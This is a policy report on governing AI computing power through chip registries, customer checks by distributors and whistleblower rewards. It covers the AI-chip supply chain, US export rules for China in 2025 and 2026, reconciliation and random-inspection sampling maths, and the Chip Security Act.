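# Chip registries, customer checks by distributors and whistleblower rewards as tools for governing AI computing power

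## How AI chips reach their buyers and what governments cannot see

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it needs. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so knowing who holds those chips gives a government some idea of who could build such a model. Governments currently have only part of this information, and policy researchers have proposed three tools for gathering more. A chip registry would record each AI chip, its owner, its location and every transfer to a new owner. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require sellers to find out who a buyer is, who controls that buyer and what the goods are for. A whistleblower programme would pay people who report violations to the authorities.

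Chip registries, customer checks and whistleblower rewards would be most immediately useful for export control, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but has trouble tracking chips after the first sale. They would also support wider proposals to oversee AI development. For example, an authority would struggle to enforce a law requiring safety measures during large training runs if it could not find the runs.

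### Why chips offer a handle on AI

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor suited to the calculations behind AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations at once and were originally developed to draw images. The H100, from the American company NVIDIA, is the usual example.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes a vast body of data. Engineers measure the work in operations, which are single arithmetic steps. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach that threshold. Twenty thousand H100s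 running at full speed with no losses would need about two months. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the servers for a cluster of that size draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Clusters have since grown, and hundreds of thousands of GPUs can now work together as a single computer, according to the *Business* chapter of NVIDIA's annual filing for fiscal 2026.

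Sastry and colleagues name Tim Hwang, who wrote about governing AI through computing power in 2018, as among the first to point out its importance. Their own paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, sets out the general argument in much more detail. They compare chips with the data, algorithms and skilled people that a developer also needs. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and whoever has it can stop others from using it. Chips also have measurable speeds, so an authority can count them and add up their computing capacity. A large cluster needs so much electricity and cooling that its owner would struggle to hide it.

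AI chips also come from only a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the market for data-centre GPUs above 90 per cent, and they note that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which the most advanced chip factories rely. The market-share figure is a few years old and may overstate NVIDIA's position today, since Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips and Huawei competes from China. Manufacturing is still highly concentrated. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) names just two foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. Cost also limits the number of buyers. A large data centre can cost several billion dollars, and NVIDIA's data-centre sales came to $194 billion in fiscal 2026. Anyone who spends on that scale needs building permits and a power supply, and getting them creates records.

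Sastry and colleagues argue for watching the hardware because restricting harmful uses of a finished product, as most regulation does, would come too late for the gravest risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes few chips, thieves can run a stolen model where no regulator reaches, and a single copy could do wide damage if, for example, it helped someone design a pathogen. To train a model, however, a developer must assemble thousands of chips, which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

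The argument has weaknesses, several of which are listed in the paper. Chips can still be counted, but these weaknesses limit what a count can show. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, so dangerous abilities eventually require less than any fixed threshold. Some narrow models may be dangerous even at a small scale, which is why the 2023 order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Records of who has which chips would themselves attract spies. A large stock of chips is also weak evidence that its owner is training anything, because companies use most AI chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. NVIDIA now calls inference the dominant workload.

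### From the designer to the data centre

NVIDIA designs its chips but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design of a chip such as the H200, the H100's successor, to a foundry, typically Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers and knows how many it has made and for whom. Other contractors then join the processor to its memory, test it and assemble the product. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and its assemblers include Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. Because all these firms work to NVIDIA's orders, NVIDIA should be able to account for every chip at this stage. A secret batch is improbable because, Sastry and colleagues judge, building a factory to make untraced, near-state-of-the-art "ghost chips" would be extremely difficult.

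Governments see less of chip manufacturing than the designer does, though US law gives them some oversight. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a foundry handling an advanced chip for a designer without approved status must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. To overcome that presumption, the foundry must investigate who the designer is and where its parent company is based.

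Governments begin to lose track of AI chips at the first sale. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, lists its direct customers, including server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators (firms that put together complete computer systems). A cloud company that buys directly from NVIDIA and installs the chips in its own buildings leaves a short trail from NVIDIA's invoice to the machine.

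Suppose instead that the H200 goes to a server maker, which puts it in a server with seven others and sells the server to a distributor, a company that buys hardware to resell. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, a smaller dealer, which sells it to a company that says it is fitting out a data centre. Each firm's ordinary sales records identify only its own buyer, so by the third sale NVIDIA no longer knows who has the chip unless a contract requires the dealers to report back. The reseller has met the final customer but may know nothing of the chip's earlier history. The buyer named on the last invoice may also be a front for somebody else, and the end user, the party that runs the chips, may be yet another company.

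NVIDIA probably has the best view of the market, but its accounts only estimate end customers' share of revenue by region. For fiscal 2026, it estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. A regulator who wanted to trace chips to street addresses would have to collect that information from firms further down the chain.

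The data centre's operator knows which machines it has and where they are, and after several resales it may be the only party that does. But the operator is often not the user, since most AI developers rent chips over the internet from cloud providers. A cloud provider knows who holds each account and, because it commonly bills by the chip-hour, how much computing each customer uses. It can also guess the type of work, since a cluster that serves users exchanges constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data from on-site storage. The purpose of the work is much harder to determine, because the chip receives a stream of low-level instructions. Sastry and colleagues warn that crude attempts to monitor workloads could expose private and commercial data. The reseller, the distributor and NVIDIA normally have no information about the cloud provider's customers.

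Buyers may also resell their chips, which puts earlier records out of date. NVIDIA tells its shareholders that software updates keep older generations of its products valuable, which is one reason to expect a lasting second-hand market. Satellite images help a little. They show large buildings with heavy cooling, but most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, and the images cannot show who is renting the machines inside.

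### What US export law reaches

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Depending on the goods and destination, BIS either weighs each application case by case or starts from a presumption of denial, which discourages people from applying.

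US export controls still apply after a chip leaves the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, including advanced chips from Taiwan. A reseller in Malaysia who sends an H200 to China without a licence therefore breaks US law, even if neither the reseller nor the chip has ever been in the United States. But BIS may not learn of the sale, because it relies on licence applications and export filings, which honest traders submit and smugglers may not. A sale between two American companies for domestic use needs no export licence, so BIS receives no application for it.

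The rules on China have changed repeatedly since the first broad controls of October 2022, and 2026 brought two large changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips up to roughly the level of the H200. BIS draws the line with two measures, memory bandwidth and "total processing performance" (TPP), its score for a chip's computing speed, which must stay below 21,000. The conditions are heavy:

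- The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer for chips as a result.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch.
- The recipient must screen its own remote users, and the applicant must list those with a base or a parent company in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries.

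Licence applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to re-export H200s to China from a third country. In February 2026, NVIDIA received a licence under the new policy to export small amounts of H200s to specific Chinese customers. When it published its annual filing soon afterwards, it had earned nothing from the programme and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

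US export controls on AI chips depend on a buyer's nationality as well as its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated a requirement from November 2023, under which an exporter needs a licence to supply restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. A Chinese company could still rent the use of restricted chips in somebody else's data centre abroad without taking delivery of them.

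In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop remote computing in third countries from undoing the limits on shipments, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US government's official term for AI.) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H200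 scores below 21,000 TPP, so a customer would need access to more than 570 of them to cross the threshold. Data centres that were already selling such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, meaning that goods reach places or users BIS did not authorise. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced.

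### Four questions about a chip

US law now depends on four facts: who owns a chip, where it is, who uses it and what they use it for. Different people hold this information. A complete set of sales records would identify the owner. The data centre operator knows the location. The cloud provider knows the user, or at least the name on the account, and often only the user knows the purpose. Sastry and colleagues point out that when computing power is rented, a regulator who knew the location and owner of every large cluster would still know little about its use.

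A Singaporean company might own several hundred servers that reached Malaysia before the November rule and rent them to the subsidiary of a Chinese retailer. The subsidiary uses them to recommend products to shoppers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so this arrangement needs no licence under the new control on remote access. If the retailer switches the same servers to training a large language model, the arrangement does need a licence. Even a perfect record of the servers' owner, location and user would not reveal the change, because all three stay the same.

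## The case for a chip registry

A registry would record a chip's owner and location, two of the four facts on which US law now depends. Advocates want a registry partly because other checks rely on it. An inspector who counts 500 servers in a Malaysian data centre learns little without knowing whether there should be 500 or 800.

### What advocates expect from it

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published an early version of the argument, written in a personal capacity by an employee of the AI developer Anthropic. The author considered ownership the easiest thing for a regulator to establish. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. A registrar could record each chip's number and owner, update the entry at each sale, and note when the chip breaks or is retired. The author thought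 this was "not a difficult technical problem", though it would take coordination and incentives, and that a government agency was the most likely registrar.

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald made a narrower case, about export control, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. It could find out by issuing licences that it would normally approve, on condition that the exporter report to it, as it already did for some high-performance computers. Random inspections would test the reports. Fist and Grunewald guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, but warned that the flow could grow to tens of thousands a year. It probably grew faster than that. Tavenner,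 in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a common ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and work out who was liable. Governments could then see how much computing power each company or country had, which they would need to know before they could agree on limits. Sastry and colleagues call their ideas "exploratory", according to *Artificial intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of their paper.

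*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), by the policy research group Convergence Analysis, examines whether the United States could adopt such a rule. NVIDIA and its American rival AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market, so the government could register new chips by dealing with two or three companies. The group expected smuggling to fall immediately and innovation to suffer little, because registration alone forbids nothing. The prediction about smuggling is less convincing, because a smuggler who files a false entry loses nothing until somebody checks it, and Convergence Analysis also describes BIS as severely underfunded.

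*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chips' owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year. That estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the paper calls its own assumptions very optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also places a registry in the near term. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agreement start with identifiers and a registry, then add random audits and on-chip security features later. In all these plans, the database itself is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in getting accurate entries into it.

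### Which chips count and how to tell them apart

The registrar needs a rule for which chips to include. BIS's performance limits for export licences are an obvious choice, because exporters already classify their products against them. But NVIDIA responded to US controls on its stronger chips by making the H800, and later the H20, for Chinese buyers. Chip designers would probably respond to a registry's fixed cut-off in the same way, by making chips that fall below it, so the registrar would have to keep revising the cut-off. The registrar could also drop old models once they no longer matter for advanced AI.

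Some powerful graphics cards can both train AI models and run video games, and tracking every enthusiast who buys one would be costly and intrusive. Most proposals therefore concentrate on data-centre chips. Fist and Grunewald would also exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection, as long as these remain a small part of the market. Eight chips fill one ordinary AI server. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips could stay under the limit by making 1,250 separate purchases through front companies. This would be laborious, and the registrar would be more likely to notice it if dealers still recorded an order number for each exempt sale.

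Each registered chip then needs an identifier. A printed serial number is enough for honest owners, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers "are not adversarially robust", meaning that they fail against someone trying to cheat. The owner of a diverted H200 could put its label on a broken chip and show that to an inspector. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes a cruder method, in which smugglers present non-functional replica servers for inspection and send the real ones elsewhere.

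Cryptography offers a stronger identifier. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and gives the registrar a matching public key. An inspector later sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The registrar checks the signature with the public key. A copied label cannot produce a valid signature, because the secret key never leaves the real chip. Sastry and colleagues also mention physically unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. They regard the cheapest way of adding an identifier without damaging the chip as an open question.

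Many AI chips can already do some of this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dependable version would take one to three years, because nobody is sure that current chips would keep their keys secret from an attacker with laboratory equipment. A correct signature also proves only that the real chip answered, not where it is. A dishonest owner could relay the inspector's question over the internet to a chip in another country, so the inspector must control the connection or verify the chip's location another way.

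### Who reports what

The registry's basic record would hold the chip's identifier, model and performance, the registered owner, the beneficial owner (the person or company that ultimately controls the registered owner), the address, and the date of the last change. The record would need an update whenever something happened to the chip. Updates are most useful when the registrar can compare them with evidence from someone else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors check entries against factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and large users' purchase and deployment data.

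| Event | Who reports | What they add to the record | Evidence for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and chip designer | Identifier, model, date | Factory logs, assemblers' counts |
| First sale | Seller and buyer | New owner, beneficial owner, destination | Invoices, customs papers |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Address and server | Site visit, signed reply from the chip |
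| Resale | Seller and buyer | New owner and address | The previous entry |
| Failure | Owner and repairer | Fault, identifier of any replacement | Warranty returns |
| Scrapping, loss or theft | Owner | Date and circumstances | Remains of the chip, police report |

The foundry and the designer both report how many chips are made, because either could understate the number. Sastry and colleagues think secret "ghost chips" are unlikely, but they suggest catching a foundry that under-reports by putting instruments on its production line and monitoring its purchases of materials.

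Both the seller and the buyer report a sale, because otherwise a dealer could send 200 chips to China and name an innocent company as the buyer. The registrar should leave the chips in the dealer's name until the buyer confirms the sale, which gives the dealer a strong reason to get that confirmation. It would be impractical for distributors to unpack and power up every chip, so the registrar has to rely on paperwork until the chips are installed and can be verified cryptographically.

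If a chip is resold several times, everyone involved could assume that somebody else had reported the sales. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study of location verification from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a single body should always know each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Some of the sales would be between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for an American duty to report such a sale and expected allies to object.

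Rentals are harder to record than sales because a cloud customer may use a chip for only an hour. A registrar could ask cloud providers to report only large or long rentals, but most of the proposals record only ownership and rely on customer checks to cover renters.

Owners also need a reason to keep entries up to date. Fines are one option, and a refundable deposit is another. The manufacturer would pay in, say, 5 per cent of a chip's price, and the registrar would repay it over five years to whoever the registry lists as the owner. A company that buys a chip would then want to be listed, and the registrar could use unclaimed deposits to identify chips that may have gone missing. The drawback is that deposits tie up capital. At $40,000 a chip, the deposit on a 20,000-chip cluster would come to $40 million, a greater burden for a new company than for Microsoft.

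### Who may read it

If the complete registry leaked, it would show NVIDIA's rivals who its customers are and how fast each AI developer is expanding. It would also give thieves and saboteurs a list of addresses. Sastry and colleagues note that an official could also leave the regulator for a competing company or another country and take the knowledge along. They also ask how corrupt or oppressive officials might use such data. Governments already demand sensitive commercial information. American businesses, for instance, must report cash payments above $10,000, but those reports are a less tempting target for spies than a chip registry would be.

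The simplest protection would be to let only the national authority read the full record. If the record were public, however, a journalist or a competitor might notice that a supposed data centre is an empty field. A registrar could allow some of this outside checking without publishing the record by answering narrow questions. For example, a company about to buy second-hand servers could submit the servers' identifiers and learn only whether the seller is the registered owner.

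Governments would also have to decide what information to share with each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that they share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs. Totals reveal less than individual records, but they can hide a diversion. If the American registrar records 5,000 chips leaving for Singapore and the Singaporean registrar counts 5,000 new arrivals from all countries, the figures match even if 1,000 of the American chips went elsewhere and 1,000 others came from Taiwan. To detect the diversion, the registrars would have to exchange the identifiers of chips that cross their borders, though they could keep their domestic records private.

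### Accounting for 600 missing chips

A registrar's main routine work is reconciliation, which means comparing what different parties report and explaining the differences. If a manufacturer reports shipping 10,000 chips of one model and data-centre owners report holding 9,400, the registrar has to account for the other 600.

There may be ordinary explanations for most of these 600 chips. Suppose that distributors have 260 in their warehouses, another 110 are in transit, the manufacturer's repair centre has taken back 90 and owners have scrapped 40. The registrar can check these 500 against stock counts, shipping papers or warranty records. For the other 100, the registrar uses the identifiers to find each chip's last recorded owner and asks what happened to it. If 96 of them trace back to one reseller that has stopped answering letters, BIS has a lead and a list of the chips to look for.

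The first subtraction can also be misleading. If 150 chips are counted twice in the 9,400 because both a seller and a buyer claim them, owners hold only 9,250 and the gap is 750. A registrar that collected only totals would miss this. By matching individual identifiers, a registrar can find double entries, identifiers that the manufacturer never issued, and chips that seem to be in two countries at once.

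A dishonest owner could sell chips and report them as broken. Fist and Grunewald estimate that about 5 per cent of AI chips in heavy use fail each year, so an owner of 10,000 chips would have about 500 genuine failures and could falsely report another 100 without raising suspicion. The registrar should therefore ask for the dead chip, or at least for evidence from an independent repairer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further and would forbid the destruction of AI chips without oversight. It would also require 14 days' notice before any transfer.

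Reconciliation works when the people reporting have different interests, or at least have not agreed on a story. If a seller and a buyer both report that 500 chips are in a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, their reports match whether or not the chips are there. The registry shows what the parties declared and where their declarations conflict, but the registrar has to send someone to check whether an undisputed entry is true.

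### How many chips to inspect

Nobody could inspect every chip, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a large gap. Let *f* be the fraction of registered chips that are not where the registry places them, and let inspectors check *n* chips chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong. The probability that all *n* checks find nothing wrong is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

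1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That chance is nearly the same for a registry of a million chips as for one of 50,000 if the same fraction is missing, because both registries are much larger than the sample.

Fist and Grunewald used this reasoning to work out how many inspections their programme would need. They wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster, from a stock of one million. That takes about 230 checks, or 460 a year to repeat the test every six months. If the stock grows to ten million, the same 10,000 chips are only 0.1 per cent of it, and the annual figure rises to roughly 5,000. Their rule of thumb is one inspection a year for every 2,000 chips. Losses on the scale of the smuggling estimate that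 Tavenner cites would be much easier to detect. If 450,000 chips were missing from a registry of ten million, 66 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **Every missing chip is in the registry.** Inspectors draw from the list, so a chip that nobody entered has no chance of selection.
- **Owners cannot predict the draw.** An owner with a month's warning could borrow chips to cover a gap.
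- **An inspector always recognises a missing chip.** If convincing substitutes hide half of a 1 per cent gap, the effective value of *f* is 0.5 per cent and 300 checks succeed only 78 per cent of the time.
- **Inspectors draw chips one by one from the whole list.** The sum changes if they choose buildings or consignments instead.

The last assumption matters because smugglers tend to take whole consignments. If a registry lists 100,000 chips in 1,000 consignments of 100, and ten entire consignments are missing, then one per cent of the chips are gone. Checking 300 chips drawn individually from the full list has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the loss. To save on travel, however, the inspectors might pick ten consignments and check 30 chips in each. The 30 chips in a consignment are either all present or all missing, so these 300 checks reveal no more than ten would, and the chance of finding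 a gap falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. The same plan would have a 97 per cent chance of success if the 1,000 missing chips were spread evenly, one from each consignment. Checking one chip in each of 300 consignments is therefore a better way to detect bulk diversion. If a check fails, the inspectors should examine the rest of that consignment.

If 1 per cent of chips were not where the registry lists them, 300 checks would find no discrepancy only about one time in twenty. This does not mean that 300 clean checks make it 95 per cent probable that smuggling is rare. A failed check may also reflect a clerical error rather than smuggling. If clerks have entered the wrong address for one chip in 200, BIS will find one or two of these errors on average in 300 checks, and it will need investigators to distinguish them from diversion.

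Fist and Grunewald suggest doing most inspections by post. Every two weeks BIS would draw chip identifiers and tell the owners to send those chips to one of about 30 American commercial offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China. Staff would check the identifier, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. They estimate that data centres already replace 13 to 100 failed chips per 2,000 each year, so removing one more for inspection would disrupt little. The range is wide because they had no public failure data for current AI chips and extrapolated from a specification sheet and an old supercomputer.

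They put the total cost at about $11 million a year, or around 5 per cent of BIS's 2023 budget, mostly for 33 staff. Three months earlier, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (2023), by Schneider, Fist and Lennart Heim, had estimated less than $5 million for 5,000 inspections a year. The gap suggests that both figures are rough. The itemised $11 million also leaves out the database itself and the time companies would spend reporting. Even so, the programme would look cheap if it worked, since 300 chips at $40,000 each are worth more than its annual cost. It is less certain that inspecting chips sent by post would give reliable results. CSET considered mail-in inspections and judged remote location checks, backed by site visits, more robust.

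### Chips sold before the registry begins

Millions of AI chips would already be in use by the time a registry opened. Fist and Grunewald would attach a reporting duty to new export licences, so it would miss most of those chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that current owners and data-centre operators report their chips, which could cover those already in use.

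The registrar would probably start with the designers' sales records. NVIDIA could supply the identifiers of the chips it had made and the names of its direct customers, and the registrar would ask those customers which chips they still had and who had bought the rest. A large cloud company could answer from its inventory, but records would be missing wherever a reseller had closed or thrown away its files. A deadline for current owners to declare their chips would fill some of the gaps, especially if it came with an amnesty for poor paperwork. A company that bought second-hand servers in good faith may not know where they came from. After the deadline, manufacturers could refuse to repair undeclared chips or provide software updates for them.

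These measures would still leave some chips unaccounted for. If designers had made five million chips and owners declared 4.5 million, the registrar could not tell how many of the other 500,000 had been scrapped and how many were in China. Smugglers who already had chips there would have no reason to declare them. The registrar could still prevent the same uncertainty about new chips, because the manufacturer's list shows when each one was made, so nobody could pass off a chip from 2028 as forgotten stock from 2025.

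The old stock would also matter less each year. Fist and Grunewald cite research finding that computing performance per dollar doubled about every two years. At that rate, a six-year-old design offers an eighth of the performance per dollar of a new one. Governments that wanted to limit AI training sooner could not rely on this gradual decline, so the draft treaty would move existing chips into declared facilities under international monitoring.

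### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own records

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, mainly concerns location verification, but it would also let the Commerce Department build part of a registry. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the Senate version would let the department verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep records of where they are and who uses them, and the House version contains a similar power. Commerce could choose not to use this power, which would not cover chips that stayed in the United States. Supporters say the bill concerns only data-centre GPUs, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

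A version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June gives Commerce a year after enactment to issue a final rule. It also requires Commerce to explain how the rule would work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay in the country, since such laws could stop a data centre there from sending its records to Washington. In November the bill was one of three on chip security under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

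NVIDIA has begun to collect some of the same information. Its Fleet Intelligence software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed BIS audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, based outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips. At $40,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $4 billion, about 2 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in fiscal 2026 alone. NVIDIA also earns money from the customers whose records it would check. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run any location-checking system, to avoid conflicts of interest, and the same reasoning applies to a register of owners.

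## The case for making distributors check their customers

A chip registry records only the names that buyers and sellers report, so a smuggler can give the name of a shell company. The seller has the best chance of noticing, because it deals with the buyer before the chips ship and can still refuse the order. A know-your-customer rule would require sellers to check the buyer on every order. US export law already requires such checks in some cases, mainly when something about an order looks wrong.

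### What a seller has to know

Some export rules apply whatever the seller believed. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods, and a dealer who ships to one of them without a licence has broken the rule even if it was a mistake. Other rules depend on what the seller knew. These usually decide whether a dealer is liable for selling to a front company, because the front company ships the chips to China itself.

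Under the export rules, "knowledge" of a violation has since 1996 included having reason to know of it and being aware that it is highly probable, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*. BIS has only recently begun to enforce this wider meaning. In July 2025 an American maker of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million in the first settlement based on it. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or service an item while knowing that somebody has broken the export rules with it or is about to. A bank, a warehouse or a repair shop can therefore be liable along with the dealer.

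BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how a seller should act under this knowledge standard. The seller first looks for red flags, which are signs that a sale may lead to diversion. If it sees none, it may rely on what the customer has told it and has "no affirmative duty" to verify anything, unless a specific rule requires it to. If it sees one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and decide whether the answers explain the red flag. A seller that still has doubts should drop the sale or put the facts before BIS, for example in a licence application. If it ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known.

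The supplement lists 29 red flags. Many could apply in any trade, such as a customer who has little business background, pays cash for something that buyers normally finance, declines routine installation, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. One describes a situation close to ordinary AI chip sales, in which a distributor places an order and the final owner or user is unknown. BIS gives this flag particular weight for advanced computing items, whose suppliers would normally have that information.

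BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind". A company may not, for instance, tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing where the goods are going, and BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can count as the whole company's.

These provisions punish a seller for ignoring warning signs or arranging not to see them, but they do not require it to look for them. Suppose a dealer gets an order for 80 H200s from a company with proper registration papers, a working website and an ordinary office address. If nothing in the order is odd, the dealer can ship under the general guidance without visiting the site where the chips will run. If the chips later turn up in Shenzhen, prosecutors must show that the dealer knew or that there were visible warning signs. Under a duty to find out, the dealer would have to visit the site before shipping, and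 skipping the visit would break the law even if the buyer was honest. An inspector could prove that violation from the dealer's files without finding any smuggled chips.

BIS took a step towards such a duty in September 2025, when it added the last of the 29 red flags. A seller that knows a foreign customer has an owner on certain restricted lists must find out how large that owner's stake is. If it cannot, it must seek a licence before going ahead, unless an exception applies, as the National Law Review explains. A dealer that never looks into ownership may never trigger this duty, because it begins only once the seller knows about the listed owner. BIS suspended the red flag in November 2025, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026.

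### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the rules of 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to make the government responsible for much of the vetting. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing for the most advanced chips worldwide. The rule gave favoured countries easier terms, and data-centre companies could apply for advance approval as "validated end users" if they met security obligations. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that BIS argued the rule could hinder American innovation and complicate relations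 with partner countries.

BIS published new guidance on chip diversion with the same announcement. Morgan Lewis describes eleven new red flags and seven checks that companies should make on new customers. One flag applies if the seller cannot determine whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Others apply if nobody knows the final installation address, or if the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. The older guidance mostly concerned strange facts that came to the seller's attention, whereas the new guidance treats missing information as a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping. BIS thus came closer to imposing a duty to find out, without changing the regulations. The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers. Ten megawatts would run up to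 about 8,000 H100s, based on the power figures from Sastry and colleagues.

BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad also strengthened the case for customer checks. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, a legal news service, the guidance means that sellers should identify each customer's parent company and headquarters before shipment.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China made customer checks a condition of favourable treatment for a licence application. The recipient in China does much of the checking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and give it to the bureau, along with an account of the site's physical security. The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must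 verify that the recipient will not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users whom the application did not disclose. The compulsory laboratory test confirms the chip's performance and does not check who the buyer is.

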